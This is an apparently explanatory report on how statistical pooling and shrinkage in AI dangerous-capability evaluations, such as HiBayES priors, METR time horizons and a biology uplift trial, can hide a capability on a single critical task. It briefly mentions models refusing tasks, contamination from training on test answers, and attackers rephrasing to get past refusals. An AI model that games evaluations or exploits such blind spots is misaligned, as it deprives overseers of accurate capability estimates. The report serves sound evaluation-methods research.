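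In *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) used written rubrics for 18 abilities, including working memory and theory of mind (working out what others think). A language model used the rubrics to rate, from 0 to 5, how much of each ability a benchmark question demands. The profiles of the six AI systems they studied varied more between abilities than between model families. They call such profiles "jagged" because a system can far exceed people in one ability and fail at something most adults find elementary. Human intuition about which tasks are similar may therefore be a poor guide to how an AI system will perform on them. This is a problem both for analysts who pool results and for those who try to fix pooling by sorting the tasks by hand.

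### Zeros that come from refusals or missing knowledge

Developers train many models to refuse dangerous requests. A model that refuses a task on all ten attempts scores 0 of 10, the same as a model that tries ten times and fails, but only the second model's score is evidence about its ability.

Suppose a model refuses every attempt at seven of ten tasks. On the other three it succeeds in 5, 6 and 6 of 10 attempts, and the critical task is one of those with 6. If analysts count the refusals as failures, the group average is 17%, and giving that average the weight of ten attempts brings the critical task's estimate to 38.5%. If they leave out the refused tasks, the average is 57% and the estimate is 58%. If the level of concern is 50%, counting refusals as failures would hide the capability. It would also overstate safety against an attacker who finds a wording that the model doesn't refuse.

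Missing knowledge has a similar effect. If a developer removes texts about viruses from the training data, the model may fail every task that depends on virology. These failures are real, but they are weak evidence about its ability to plan an experiment or write software, so it is a mistake to count them against tasks that don't need the missing knowledge.

When the model refuses only the critical task, pooling improves the estimate for that task by raising it above zero. The estimate is still likely to be too low, because it counts ten refusals as ten failed attempts. Analysts would do better to treat the result as missing and repeat the task with a version of the model that doesn't refuse.

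A question's wording can also produce zeros. Jo and Wilson point out that each benchmark question usually has only one wording, and that changes in phrasing or format shift AI performance systematically. Ten attempts at the same wording all share this shift, so more attempts don't average it out.

### Training that raises one skill

One of an AI model's skills can improve without the others, though analysts might expect them to develop together, as human abilities tend to. A developer can train a model intensively on one kind of problem, especially if a program can score the answers automatically. Success at writing exploits might then rise from 5% to 60% while the other skills in the suite barely change.

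Results from before this training are a poor basis for the population distribution. A prior based on an older model's failures, like the Beta(1, 14) for the twelve-task suite, may describe that model accurately but the new one badly, and it biases the estimate downward for the skill that has changed.

A high score can also come from training on the test itself, a problem known as contamination. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, lists it among the reasons benchmark scores are unreliable guides to ability. If the training data contained the solution to the critical task, the raw score on that task is too high, and pooling moves it in the right direction by lowering it. But the size of the correction would be right only by coincidence, because it depends on the other tasks and the number of attempts, which are unrelated to the leak.

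### Tasks that are prerequisites of others

Some suites contain both a complete attack and separate tests of its steps, and at least one laboratory trial had tasks that were prerequisites for others. If no step is easier within the full attack than on its own, the full attack can't succeed more often than the hardest step. Pooling ignores this one-sided limit and treats the tasks symmetrically.

Suppose the model succeeds at three steps in 9, 8 and 1 of 10 attempts and never completes the full attack in ten attempts. The average over the four tasks is 45%. If pooling gives that average the weight of ten attempts, the estimate for the full attack is about 23%, even though the hardest step succeeds only about 10% of the time. If the steps succeed independently at their observed rates, the probability of completing all three is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.1, or about 7%. The pooled estimate is about three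 times as high because success on the easy steps raises the average.

Suppose the model completes the full attack in 6 of 10 attempts but scores 0 of 10 on a separate test of one step. Pooling uses the zero to lower the estimate for the full attack. But the model has completed that step, or found a way around it, six times. If a model without the required skills had a 1% chance of guessing its way through each attempt, the probability of exactly six successes in ten would be about 2 in 10 billion. The zero is more plausibly explained by a fault in the separate test, a refusal by the model, or another route through the full attack.

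Jo and Wilson describe a Bayesian network model that represents skills as a graph in which some depend on others. Each result updates the probabilities throughout the graph. Such a model needs the correct dependencies, but for a new hazard, experts have to guess at these.

### A population with the wrong shape

Exchangeability allows a population distribution of any shape, including one with two peaks, so tasks may still be exchangeable even if the analyst's curve fits them badly.

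Success rates in agent evaluations often have two peaks. Luettgau and colleagues tested four language models on GAIA, a benchmark of 165 tasks for AI assistants at three levels of difficulty, with about ten attempts per task. They also varied how much two of the models reasoned before answering, which brought the total to 11,650 attempts. Success rates by task clustered unevenly near 0 and near 1, and intermediate rates were rare. On most tasks, the models either succeeded every time or failed every time. Luettgau and colleagues call this a common finding for agents and suggest that many of the tasks are too easy or too hard to tell models apart.

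A single bell curve describes such data badly unless it is very wide. If the curve is centred at a logit of 0 with a standard deviation of 1, about 83% of tasks should have success rates between 20% and 80%, where GAIA has few. Under this model, extreme results are partly luck, so the most probable success rate is 84% for a task with ten successes in ten attempts and 16% for a task with none in ten. A standard deviation of 4 would place more than half of the tasks below 10% or above 90%, which is closer to the data, but it would shrink the estimates so little that pooling would add little.

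Luettgau and colleagues instead recommend a beta-binomial model, which uses a beta distribution for the population, as in the twelve-task suite. When both parameters are below 1, the distribution has peaks at 0 and 1. With Beta(0.2, 0.2), for example, the estimate is 98% after ten successes in ten attempts, 2% after ten failures, and 60% after six successes in ten.

The beta-binomial model predicted the GAIA results better than an ordinary binomial model. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the distribution's shape, because the beta-binomial model also has a separate success rate for each combination of AI model, task and amount of reasoning. But both models included the three difficulty levels, so the comparison does show that a rough difficulty rating leaves a lot unexplained.

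### The evidence for borrowing

AI models that do well on one benchmark still usually do well on others. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, finds a median correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks of the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks of different categories. If skills were independent, these figures would be near zero. A model's general level is therefore useful information when estimating a particular skill.

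Researchers study this pattern with latent-factor models, which psychologists developed for human intelligence tests. In these models, each score is a weighted sum of one or more underlying abilities, called factors, plus a remainder specific to the test. Researchers estimate the factors that best explain the correlations between scores. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), a single factor accounts for 75% of the variance in the scores of 156 language models on ten benchmarks.

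In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) used a July 2026 leaderboard and found 96 model configurations with scores on all twelve of its benchmarks. Every pair of benchmarks was positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.79. The first principal component, the weighted combination of scores that captures the most variation, accounted for 79.4% of it. The four benchmarks that measure economically useful work didn't form a factor of their own.

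Zhu then tested whether one general score is enough to predict results on a benchmark left out of the analysis. For the four economic benchmarks, using several factors instead of one reduced squared error by 0.037 (95% interval 0.019 to 0.055), on a scale where the scores have a variance of 1. The gain is small, and it reversed with prediction methods based on decision trees. So there is some evidence of real abilities beyond the general one, even where the usual test for the number of factors finds only one.

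Kearns analysed a much larger and older group of 4,395 open models on 19 reasoning tasks. The average correlation between tasks was 0.64, but individual pairs ranged from 0.11 to 0.93. The highest was between two tasks about recalling the properties of listed objects, and the lowest was between a test of sports knowledge and a logic puzzle about liars. Part of the correlation comes from model size, since larger models do better at almost everything. After Kearns accounted for the number of parameters, the average fell to 0.48 and a few correlations became slightly negative.

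In Kearns's standard factor model, the dominant factor explained 72% of the communal variance, which is the variance that the factors explain together. Communal variance excludes variation specific to each task, so the dominant factor leaves more than 28% of the total variation unexplained. When Kearns let model size influence the factors and used a logistic curve for the scores, the largest factor's share dropped to 41%, and the next factor's share was 36%. Earlier studies disagree about the number of factors. The *ADELE technical blog*, which describes a method for annotating what test questions demand, contrasts one study that found three factors with another that found one. It attributes such conflicts partly to test collections that don't cover the relevant abilities broadly enough.

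Time has a similar effect to size. Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* warns that comparing models released years apart inflates the correlations, because such models differ on almost any task. In Zhu's data, release date alone accounts for half of the variation in the leading factor. Adjusting for it reduced that factor's share of the common variance from 74.5% to 59.6%.

Even with a strong general factor, a model's results on individual benchmarks can differ substantially from its overall level. If the factor accounts for 79% of the variance, the remaining variation has a standard deviation of √0.21, or about 46% of the total standard deviation. A model that is average overall could easily be half a standard deviation better than average on a particular benchmark. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports a second pattern after removing the general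 one, named after Anthropic's Claude models. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports a first component that accounts for 90% of the variance across five benchmarks, yet a correlation of only 0.04 between a programming test and a test of hard general knowledge. That correlation may be based on as few as five models, the minimum for each pair of benchmarks.

*AI Cartography* (2026) describes a single-factor model as treating all variance the factor doesn't explain as measurement error specific to the item. This simplification is convenient for ranking AI models. But in a dangerous-capability suite, a large residual on the critical task may reflect a real skill that evaluators are looking for and that the AI model's general level didn't predict.

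Another limitation is that these studies measure correlations across many AI models, whereas an analyst pooling tasks within one suite often has results from only one model. Suppose success on an easy task rises from 70% to 95% as models improve, while success on a hard task rises from 1% to 5%. The two could be perfectly correlated across models, but the average of one model's results would be a bad estimate for either task. High correlations support borrowing information across tasks about a model's general ability, provided that the analyst accounts for each task's difficulty. Item response theory, the standard approach in educational testing, does this by making the probability of success depend on ability minus difficulty. The correlations give much less support to shrinking every task's estimate toward the same average.

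Each benchmark in these studies also contains many questions, so the peculiarities of individual questions partly cancel out. For instance, each of Kearns's 19 tasks averages over at least 146 questions. A suite's critical task is a single task, so its peculiarities are not averaged out in this way.

### Pooling among similar tasks

The usual repair is conditional exchangeability. The statistical model predicts each task's logit from a known feature *x*, such as the logarithm of the time the task takes a human, and treats only the leftover differences *u* as exchangeable:

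$$\operatorname{logit}(\theta_i)=\beta_0+\beta_1x_i+u_i,\qquad u_i\sim N(0,\tau^2)$$

If the model includes a feature of the tasks, each task's estimate shrinks toward the prediction for similar tasks instead of the overall average. Analysts can use several features at once, or sort the tasks into groups with separate averages. If they suspect that the tasks fall into groups but don't know which task belongs to which group, they can use a mixture model.

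One example is the dispute over the death rates that Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people, published for individual hospitals on its Hospital Compare website. Its statistical model adjusted for how ill the patients were, then shrank each hospital's rate toward the national average, with the largest shifts for hospitals with few patients. The model assumed that a hospital's true death rate was unrelated to how many patients it treated.

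For heart attacks, this assumption conflicted with earlier research, which suggested that patients die more often at hospitals that treat few heart attacks. The model therefore pulled its estimates of small hospitals' death rates toward an average that was too low for them, and the resulting estimates were serious underestimates. Adding the number of patients to the model made the estimates for small hospitals much more accurate.

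Suppose, for illustration, that the national death rate is 15%, the rate at small hospitals is 20%, and the group rate used for shrinkage gets as much weight as data from 90 patients. A small hospital where 7 of 30 patients died has an observed rate of 23%. Shrinking that toward the national rate gives 17%, which looks nearly normal, while shrinking it toward the small-hospital rate gives 21%.

Medicare's administrators asked a committee of statisticians to address objections to how they assessed hospitals. In *Statistical Issues in Assessing Hospital Performance* (Ash, Fienberg and colleagues, 2012), the committee kept the principle of shrinkage and recommended that developers of hospital performance measures consider better targets for it. According to the Institute of Mathematical Statistics, the committee's goal was to use "the best possible information for each hospital". For a hospital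 with 30 patients, that has to include more than its own 30 results. Giving up shrinkage would also cause errors, since common ways of picking the best 10% of hospitals tend to favour small ones even though larger hospitals do better on the whole.

A possible complaint about the new target is that it penalizes good hospitals for being small. In an abstract for the American Public Health Association, a member of the committee's panel argued that the expected death rate should reflect both a hospital's size and its proven efforts to improve quality. Good hospitals of any size would then have a better chance of recognition. Adding relevant features to a model makes a hospital's assessment depend less on one crude group.

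A later hospital model, in *Evaluating Risk-Adjusted Hospital Performance Using Large-Scale Data on Mortality Rates*, writes the repair into its formula:

$$\operatorname{logit}(\pi_h)=b_h+f(V_h)+X_h^{\top}\beta$$

Here π is a probability of death that the model uses to calculate a hospital's expected death rate, *X* describes the patients, *V* is the hospital's number of patients, *f* is a curve, and *b* is the remainder specific to the hospital.

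Evaluations of AI models can have the same problem as Hospital Compare. Long tasks are harder, and evaluators may run them fewer times because each attempt costs more. The number of attempts then predicts the success rate, just as the number of patients predicted the death rate. Pooling would pull the estimates for long tasks most strongly toward an average dominated by easier tasks, so those estimates would usually be too high. Including task length in the statistical model would remove much of this error.

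### When the critical task is alone in its group

Conditional exchangeability works only if there are comparable tasks. In a suite with one complete network attack and eleven short exercises, the complete attack is the only member of its group, so the group's average is that task's own result. If an analyst gives this group a separate average and assumes nothing about it, the critical task is no longer pooled with any other. Its estimate is again the observed rate, with a wide interval because there were only ten attempts.

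Adding task length to the model may not help either. If the short exercises take a human between ten minutes and two hours and the attack takes 20 hours, the model must extrapolate far beyond the other data, and a line through the short tasks might predict a success rate near zero for the attack. If length explains the results on the short tasks well, the leftover spread τ is small, and the model pulls its estimate for the attack strongly toward that prediction. A model that fits eleven tasks well could therefore hide success on the twelfth more thoroughly than a model without any features.

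The analyst can instead assume that the groups' averages themselves come from a common distribution. Suppose this distribution is centred at a logit of −3, tasks within a group differ with a standard deviation of 1, and the groups' averages differ with a standard deviation of ω. For a task with 6 successes in 10 attempts that is the only member of its group, the two sources of variation combine to a standard deviation of √(1 + ω²). The most probable success rate then depends on ω and on the number of attempts:

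| Difference between groups (ω) | 6 of 10 attempts | 60 of 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36% | 57% |
| 1 | 46% | 58% |
| 2 | 54% | 59% |

With ten attempts, the estimate can be above or below 50% depending on the choice of ω. A single task isn't enough to show how far its group's average is from the others, because a high score could equally come from an unusual group or from an unusual task in an ordinary group. The other groups provide some information about ω, but if there are only three, it has to be estimated from three averages. The result therefore depends largely on the analyst's assumption about ω, unless the evaluators can run many more attempts at the critical task.

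## Do published AI evaluations pool in a way that could hide a capability?

According to NIST, few AI evaluators were using mixed models in early 2026, so there are few published examples. One of them, a laboratory trial, uses partial pooling to estimate an upper limit on how much AI helps beginners with potentially dangerous work.

### A trial with five laboratory tasks

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading language models of mid-2025, without the safety classifiers that normally block some requests. For eight weeks the participants worked without guidance, using harmless materials, on five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence.

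The trial measures how much language models improve people's results, not how often a model succeeds by itself. Its main measure is the risk ratio, the success rate with language models divided by the success rate without them. The counts below follow from the ratios and differences that Hong and colleagues report.

| Task | Internet only | With language models | Risk ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
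| Pipetting | 59 of 76 | 63 of 77 | 1.05 | 0.89 to 1.25 |
| Cell culture | 42 of 76 | 53 of 77 | 1.25 | 0.97 to 1.62 |
| Molecular cloning | 14 of 76 | 12 of 77 | 0.85 | 0.42 to 1.69 |
| Virus production | 9 of 76 | 14 of 77 | 1.54 | 0.72 to 3.29 |
| RNA quantification | 5 of 76 | 8 of 77 | 1.58 | 0.57 to 4.43 |

None of these differences is statistically significant, although cell culture comes close. The main outcome was success at all three core tasks (cell culture, cloning and virus production). Only 4 people with language models and 5 without managed it, for a ratio of 0.79.

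With so few successes, the separate task results could support few conclusions. After seeing them, Hong and colleagues fitted four Bayesian models to all five tasks. Two treated the tasks independently and two pooled them partially. One model of each kind also allowed for differences in skill between participants.

They chose among the four models by leave-one-out cross-validation, which predicts each result from a model fitted to the other results. The score is the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities the model assigned to the actual results, so a score closer to zero is better. The pooled model with participant skill scored −309.0 and the independent version scored −310.8, each with a standard error of about 16. Those standard errors overstate the uncertainty in the difference, because both models predict the same results, but the difference is small in any case. Across the 765 results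 (153 people and five tasks), pooling raised the probability assigned to the actual result by an average of about a quarter of one percent. Allowing for participant skill improved the score by more than 50.

This test can't show whether a sixth task would resemble the five. When the model predicts one person's result in cell culture, it already uses everyone else's results on that task. A test of similarity between tasks would have to leave out a whole task, and it wouldn't be very informative with only five.

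The chosen model estimates a 1.42-fold improvement for a new "typical" task, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. It also estimates a ratio of 1.32 for the core tasks, where the observed ratio was 0.79. The pooled estimate may well be more accurate, since the observed ratio is based on nine successes.

### What the 2.62-fold limit covers

Hong and colleagues conclude that effects above 2.62-fold are unlikely for a typical task. That limit applies to a particular bottleneck only if the bottleneck is exchangeable with the five tasks in the trial, and even then the model gives a 2.5% probability that the effect is larger.

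The separate intervals for two of the tasks extend further, to 3.3 for virus production and 4.4 for RNA quantification. At the upper limit for RNA quantification, language models would raise success from 7% to 29%. The trial doesn't show an effect this large, but its data on that task, 13 successes among 153 people, are too few to rule one out. The combined interval has a lower upper limit because it pools data across the tasks.

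The trial can establish little about differences between tasks. If all five had the same true ratio, the squared distances of their results from the weighted average, measured in standard errors on a logarithmic scale, should add up to about 4. A rough calculation from the published intervals gives about 2.9. So the results are compatible with a single ratio for every task, but also with a much larger effect on one of the two hardest tasks, where the standard errors are four to six times as large as for pipetting. The width of the interval for a new task therefore depends partly on the prior for how much the ratio varies between tasks.

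The ratio should also differ between tasks because their baseline success rates differ. In pipetting, 78% of the internet-only group succeeded, so no amount of help could have produced a ratio above 1.29. For RNA quantification, the ceiling is about 15. The statistical model uses odds, which have no such ceiling, but the same change in odds still produces different risk ratios. Doubling the odds of success gives a ratio of 1.13 for pipetting and 1.88 for RNA quantification. Bottlenecks tend to be hard tasks, so an analyst should expect a larger ratio for a bottleneck than for a typical task, even if language models improve the odds equally on both.

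The models' help also differed by task. In the transcripts, participants got usable step-by-step instructions for cell culture but struggled with cloning, where the models often produced wrong DNA sequences. If later models stopped making those errors, the effect on cloning could rise without a similar rise in the other tasks. Hong and colleagues call each task a "distinct laboratory skill" when they explain why they didn't correct for testing several outcomes. That description makes it harder to assume that the tasks' effects come from a common population.

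The results also overlap, because participants had to succeed at cell culture before they could attempt virus production. Among those who did, 14 of 53 with language models and 9 of 42 without produced the virus, which gives a ratio of 1.23 instead of 1.54. This comparison is no longer randomised, because the people who passed cell culture in the two groups may differ. But it suggests that about half of the apparent effect on virus production (on a logarithmic scale) comes from cell culture, which is also a separate task in the pooled model.

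Hong and colleagues acknowledge most of these difficulties. They write that prerequisites, participants' choices about what to attempt and different starting dates prevent a clean estimate of the effect on any single task. They had planned the trial assuming that 19% of the internet-only group and 40% of the other group would complete the core tasks, but 7% and 5% did. At those rates, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. They also warn against treating the results as an estimate of "worst-case frontier risk", partly because models and users will improve. The language models in the trial are now more than a year old.

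The paper reports every task separately and also analyses progress through each task without pooling, so pooling hides nothing in it. But if someone quotes the 2.62 without the table, that could hide a capability from a reader.

### The priors in HiBayES

HiBayES, the framework that Luettgau and colleagues developed at AISI, is a general tool, so its treatment of the spread could affect many evaluations. It arranges results in levels. Questions belong to subdomains, subdomains to domains, and each AI model has its own set of domains. On the logit scale, each level varies around the one above it:

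$$\text{domain}_{ij}=\text{model}_i+\sigma_{\text{domain}}\,z_{ij},\qquad \text{subdomain}_{ijk}=\text{domain}_{ij}+\sigma_{\text{subdomain}}\,z_{ijk}$$

The *z* terms have a standard normal distribution, and each σ is the spread at its level. The estimate for a subdomain is therefore pulled toward the estimate for its domain, and the estimate for a domain is pulled toward the AI model's overall level.

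Each σ has a half-normal prior, the positive half of a bell curve centred at zero. In their worked examples, Luettgau and colleagues use HalfNormal(0.1) for domains and subdomains and HalfNormal(0.5) for tasks in the agent benchmark GAIA. These priors give a 95% probability that the spread is below 0.2 for domains and subdomains, and below 1 for GAIA tasks.

These numbers are easier to judge as success rates. If tasks vary around 6.7%, the average in the twelve-task suite, then a spread of 0.1 puts 95% of tasks between 5.5% and 8.0%, and a spread of 0.5 puts 95% between 2.6% and 16%. Few people would accept the first range as realistic for a set of hacking tasks, and even with the second, a task with a 60% success rate would almost never occur.

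In the published example for domains, the narrow prior did not visibly distort the estimates. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, answered 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions. The estimates were 47% for coding and 84% for reasoning, close to the observed rates. They are nearly 1.8 apart on the logit scale, far more than a spread of 0.1 would allow, so the data must have pushed the estimated spread well above the values the prior favours. If the spread had stayed at 0.1, the coding estimate would have risen to about 53%, even with 1,257 questions.

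A dangerous-capability suite with ten attempts per task gives the data much less influence. Take the critical task with 6 successes in 10 attempts again. Its observed logit is 0.41, with a sampling variance of 1/(10 × 0.6 × 0.4), or 0.42, and the logit of the group average is −2.64. With the spread held at 0.1, the shrinkage formula gives

$$B=\frac{0.42}{0.42+0.1^2}\approx 0.98,\qquad \hat\theta\approx 7\%$$

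With the spread held at 0.5, *B* is 0.63 and the estimate is about 18%. Both figures use a normal approximation and treat the spread and the group average as known.

A full fit would also estimate the spread from the data, and the result would depend on the prior. A rough calculation for the twelve-task suite suggests that with HalfNormal(0.5), the estimated spread would rise to around 1 and the critical task's estimate would rise to more than a third. With HalfNormal(0.1), the spread would barely change and the task's estimate would stay below 10%. Under this narrower prior, the density at a spread of 1 is e⁵⁰ times smaller than the density near zero, and one surprising result in ten attempts can't outweigh that.

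It would be unfair to conclude that HiBayES hides capabilities, because Luettgau and colleagues never apply HalfNormal(0.1) to single tasks with ten attempts each. Their beta-binomial model for GAIA also includes another source of variation between tasks. In that model, φ acts as the group's weight in attempts and has a prior mean of 10. With φ at 10, the critical task's estimate would be (6 + 0.67)/(10 + 10), or 33%. The data can lower φ further, and GAIA has far more data than the twelve-task suite.

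Luettgau and colleagues also advise analysts to run prior predictive checks, which simulate results from the priors alone to see whether they look reasonable. For the twelve-task suite, such a check would quickly show that a spread of 0.1 is too small. On the HiBayES software page, they recommend the package for analysts who have already explored their data and proposed candidate models. But the package is also meant to make it easy to repeat evaluations in the same way, so an analyst could copy a prior from a benchmark with thousands of questions into a suite with a dozen tasks, and the output might still look normal.

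### METR's correction to its time horizons

Shrinkage can distort results without any pooling of tasks, as an error in a well-known measure of AI progress shows. METR, an organisation that tests how well AI agents work on their own, estimates each model's 50% time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, at which the model should succeed half the time. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a suite of about 230 tasks, usually with eight attempts at each. For each AI model, METR fits

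$$\operatorname{logit}(p)=\beta\,(\log h-\log t)$$

where *p* is the probability of success, *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the horizon and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

Until 3 March 2026, the fitting procedure also penalised large values of β. Such a penalty, called regularisation, makes estimates more stable by keeping a parameter near a default value. The default here was zero, which gives a flat curve on which longer tasks are no harder than short ones. The penalty therefore made every curve too shallow, which raised the 50% horizons of strong models and lowered those of weak ones. When METR removed the penalty's effect, recent models' horizons fell by up to 20%.

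The mistake was therefore unrelated to masking, and it overstated the strongest models' abilities. METR fits each AI model separately and doesn't pull individual tasks toward an average success rate. But it does assume more similarity between tasks than partial pooling would. Its formula has no term for leftover differences between tasks, so all tasks of the same length get the same predicted success rate. This complete pooling among tasks of equal length is a reasonable simplification for summarising a model's general level. It would be a poor way to estimate success on one critical task, and METR doesn't use it for that.

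METR did test a form of pooling across AI models, by giving them all the same slope. It left whole families of similar tasks out of the fit, then predicted each model's results on them. The common slope predicted those results better than any of the alternatives. It also lowered the estimated horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest model on this measure at the time, from about 12 hours to a little over 8.

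So pooling can substantially lower the most capable model's score and still improve predictions. But as with the James–Stein guarantee, the improvement is an average, here over many AI models and families of tasks. It doesn't show that the lower score is more accurate for Opus 4.6.

### One model, very uneven gains

METR's post also describes a model that improved sharply on a few tasks. METR compared Claude Opus 4.6 with its predecessor, Opus 4.5, on the six public tasks where Opus 4.5 had not succeeded every time. Four of the six are from RE-Bench, a set of AI research engineering tasks.

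| Public task | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: training a small chat model | 0% | 100% |
| RE-Bench: programming-contest solutions in Rust | 25% | 100% |
| RE-Bench: small-scale scaling laws | 25% | 86% |
| RE-Bench: repairing a model's embedding | 50% | 100% |
| Finding a formula that fits data | 0% | 83% |
| Judging which of two options does worse | 0% | 0% |

When METR left out all the public tasks, about 15% of the suite, the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. For most other models the change was only 5–10%. A model may have seen the answers to public tasks in training. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and METR ran simple checks and found no sign that the model had memorised the RE-Bench tasks. METR thinks the scores are probably genuine and notes that Opus 4.6 is good at optimisation problems in general.

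METR chose these tasks because the older model had room to improve on them, so they exaggerate how uneven the gains were across the whole suite. Even so, they show that performance can go from complete failure to complete success on one task from one model version to the next, while not improving on another. Under the twelve-task suite's fixed Beta(1, 14) prior, eight successes in eight attempts at such a task would give an estimate of only (1 + 8)/(15 + 8), or 39%. METR's table gives the raw rates, so the jump is easy to see.

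Differences between fields can be just as large. The UK AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* reports that performance varied greatly across areas of cybersecurity. The institute concluded that a low score in one area was not enough to judge how much a model could help in another. An analyst can still pool across areas, but only with a prior that allows large differences between them.

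### Raw scores, averages and thresholds

Most evaluators have used simpler methods than any of these. Luettgau and colleagues wrote in 2025 that most evaluation reports gave single figures with no measure of uncertainty. They also said that developers' safety frameworks, including Anthropic's, rely on fixed values to decide when a model has crossed a threshold. They objected that with a threshold of 25%, a score of 24.9% would count as harmless and one of 25.1% as risky, although no realistic test could tell the two apart.

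A report that compares each task's raw score with a threshold can't hide a capability through shrinkage. AISI's May 2026 results for its simulated company networks are close to this, since they give the number of completed attempts for each network. The reported result for "The Last Ones", 6 successes in 10 attempts, doesn't depend on the model's results on other tasks.

Averaging over the whole suite, by contrast, is complete pooling. A reader who saw only the 6.7% average for the twelve-task suite could not tell that the model succeeds at the critical task more than half the time, whereas even partial pooling with the fixed prior puts that task at 28%. Switching from suite averages to partial pooling would usually make a single dangerous capability easier to notice.

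An average over all questions also gives more weight to tasks with more questions. In the HiBayES example with coding and reasoning questions, this average is about 78%, because there are more than five times as many reasoning questions. Luettgau and colleagues instead place the overall level midway between the two domains. Neither summary shows that the model answered fewer than half of the coding questions correctly.

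These remarks about common practice are from 2025, and developers have since published many new system cards, the reports on abilities and risks that accompany a model's release. The newer ones may not all report results in the same way. For each one, it matters whether the developer reports the result for the critical task separately, and whether the figure compared with a threshold is a raw rate, an average or a pooled estimate.

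A masked result can also do more harm when it comes early in testing. In its early account, the UK AI Security Institute describes three levels of testing: quick automated tests, then manual work if the results are worrying or surprising, then extensive testing by experts if necessary. Evaluators who pool results at the first level and look only at the pooled figures might never run the later tests that could reveal a capability hidden by the pooling. The institute lists false negatives at the lower levels as an open problem, though it doesn't discuss pooling as a cause.

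None of the three sources (the trial by Hong and colleagues, the HiBayES paper and METR's post) documents a case of masking. To show one, evaluators would need raw and pooled results for a critical task that fall on opposite sides of a level of concern, and enough later attempts to confirm that the raw result was closer to the truth. If an organisation publishes only pooled estimates, it is almost impossible for outsiders to find such a case.

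## What do heavy-tailed priors do with an extreme task?

Widening the population distribution shrinks the critical task's estimate less, but it also weakens pooling for ordinary tasks. A heavy-tailed prior keeps most tasks close together while giving extreme ones more probability than a normal distribution does. It can therefore shrink ordinary results strongly while moving extreme ones only a little.

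### How the tails determine the pull

Tweedie's formula shows how the shape of the population distribution affects a single estimate. For an observed result *y* with a true value θ and normal sampling error of variance *V*, the posterior mean is

$$E(\theta\mid y)=y+V\,\frac{d}{dy}\log m(y)$$

Here *m*(*y*) is the marginal density, the probability of each possible result before the test, allowing for both differences between tasks and sampling error. The formula follows from differentiating *m*, which averages the bell curve of sampling error over all values of θ. The slope of that curve is the curve times (θ − *y*)/*V*, so *m*′(*y*) equals *m*(*y*) times (E(θ | *y*) − *y*)/*V*, and rearranging gives the formula. Where the marginal density falls steeply, the estimate moves a long way toward the group.

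Bradley Efron named the formula after Maurice Tweedie, but according to *Local empirical Bayes correction for Bayesian modeling* (2025), Koenker and Gu found that Dyson had introduced it in 1926. *An Old Look at Empirical Bayes* (2026) stresses that the formula is an identity for any proper prior (one that integrates to 1) and depends on the prior only through *m*. Geneticists with results for a huge number of gene variants can therefore estimate *m* from the data without specifying a prior, as *Review and further developments in statistical corrections for Winner's Curse* describes. A dozen tasks are far too few for that, so evaluators have to assume a shape for the prior.

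Let *d* be the distance between the observed result and the group mean. With a normal population of variance *A*, the slope of log *m* gets steeper in proportion to *d*, so the pull grows without limit. A double-exponential population has a density proportional to exp(−|θ − μ|/*b*), where μ is the group mean and *b* the scale. Its logarithm falls in a straight line on each side, so the pull levels off. The density of a Student-t distribution falls only as a power of the distance, and its logarithm flattens out. The pull then fades as the result gets more extreme:

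$$\text{normal: }\frac{V}{V+A}\,d\qquad \text{double-exponential: }\to\frac{V}{b}\qquad \text{Student-t: }\approx\frac{(\nu+1)\,V}{d}$$

The degrees of freedom, ν, control how heavy the tails are. With ν = 1 the distribution is Cauchy, whose tails are so heavy that it has no mean, and with a large ν it is almost normal. The second and third expressions hold only far from the group mean.

### The critical task under different populations

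The critical task in the twelve-task suite had 6 successes in 10 attempts, which is 0.41 on the logit scale, or 3.04 above the group mean of −2.64. Its sampling variance is about 0.42 under the normal approximation. The table treats the group mean and the spread as known. Each estimate is the posterior mean on the logit scale, converted back to a success rate.

| Population | Standard deviation | Pull (logits) | Estimate | Probability of a true rate above 50% |
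|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.50 | 1.90 | 18% | Below 0.01% |
| Normal, wider | 0.87 | 1.09 | 34% | 9% |
| Double-exponential, scale 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.83 | 39% | 25% |
| Student-t, 3 degrees of freedom, scale 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.63 | 44% | 38% |

For the Student-t population, the simple expression gives a pull of 4 × 0.42 / 3.04, or 0.55, and an estimate of 46%. The 44% in the table comes from numerical integration over the whole distribution. Using the exact binomial likelihood instead of the normal approximation also gives 44%.

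The heavy tails explain only part of the increase from 18% to 44%. A t distribution's standard deviation is larger than its scale. Here the standard deviation is 0.87, and a normal population with that standard deviation already gives 34%. The t's advantage over this wider normal is that it pools the critical task less and an ordinary task more. A task with one success in ten moves 75% of the way to the group mean under the t, compared with 60% under the wider normal.

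The other eleven tasks still have a large effect on the critical task's estimate. Without pooling, the probability that its true rate is above 50% would be 73%, about twice the figure under the t prior.

### When the prior and the data conflict

A result far from the group mean conflicts with the prior, and the tails determine how the conflict is resolved. Write *e* for the sampling error, so that the true value is *y* − *e*. If *f* is the distribution of errors and π the population distribution, then

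$$p(e\mid y)\ \propto\ f(e)\,\pi(y-e)$$

For a t distribution, π(*y* − *e*) hardly changes over the plausible errors when *y* is far out, because a power of the distance changes little between 20 and 21 units. This second factor therefore has almost no effect, and the analyst judges the task by its own results. With a double-exponential population, the second factor favours lower true values by the same amount however far out *y* lies, while with a normal population it favours them more strongly as *y* moves away.

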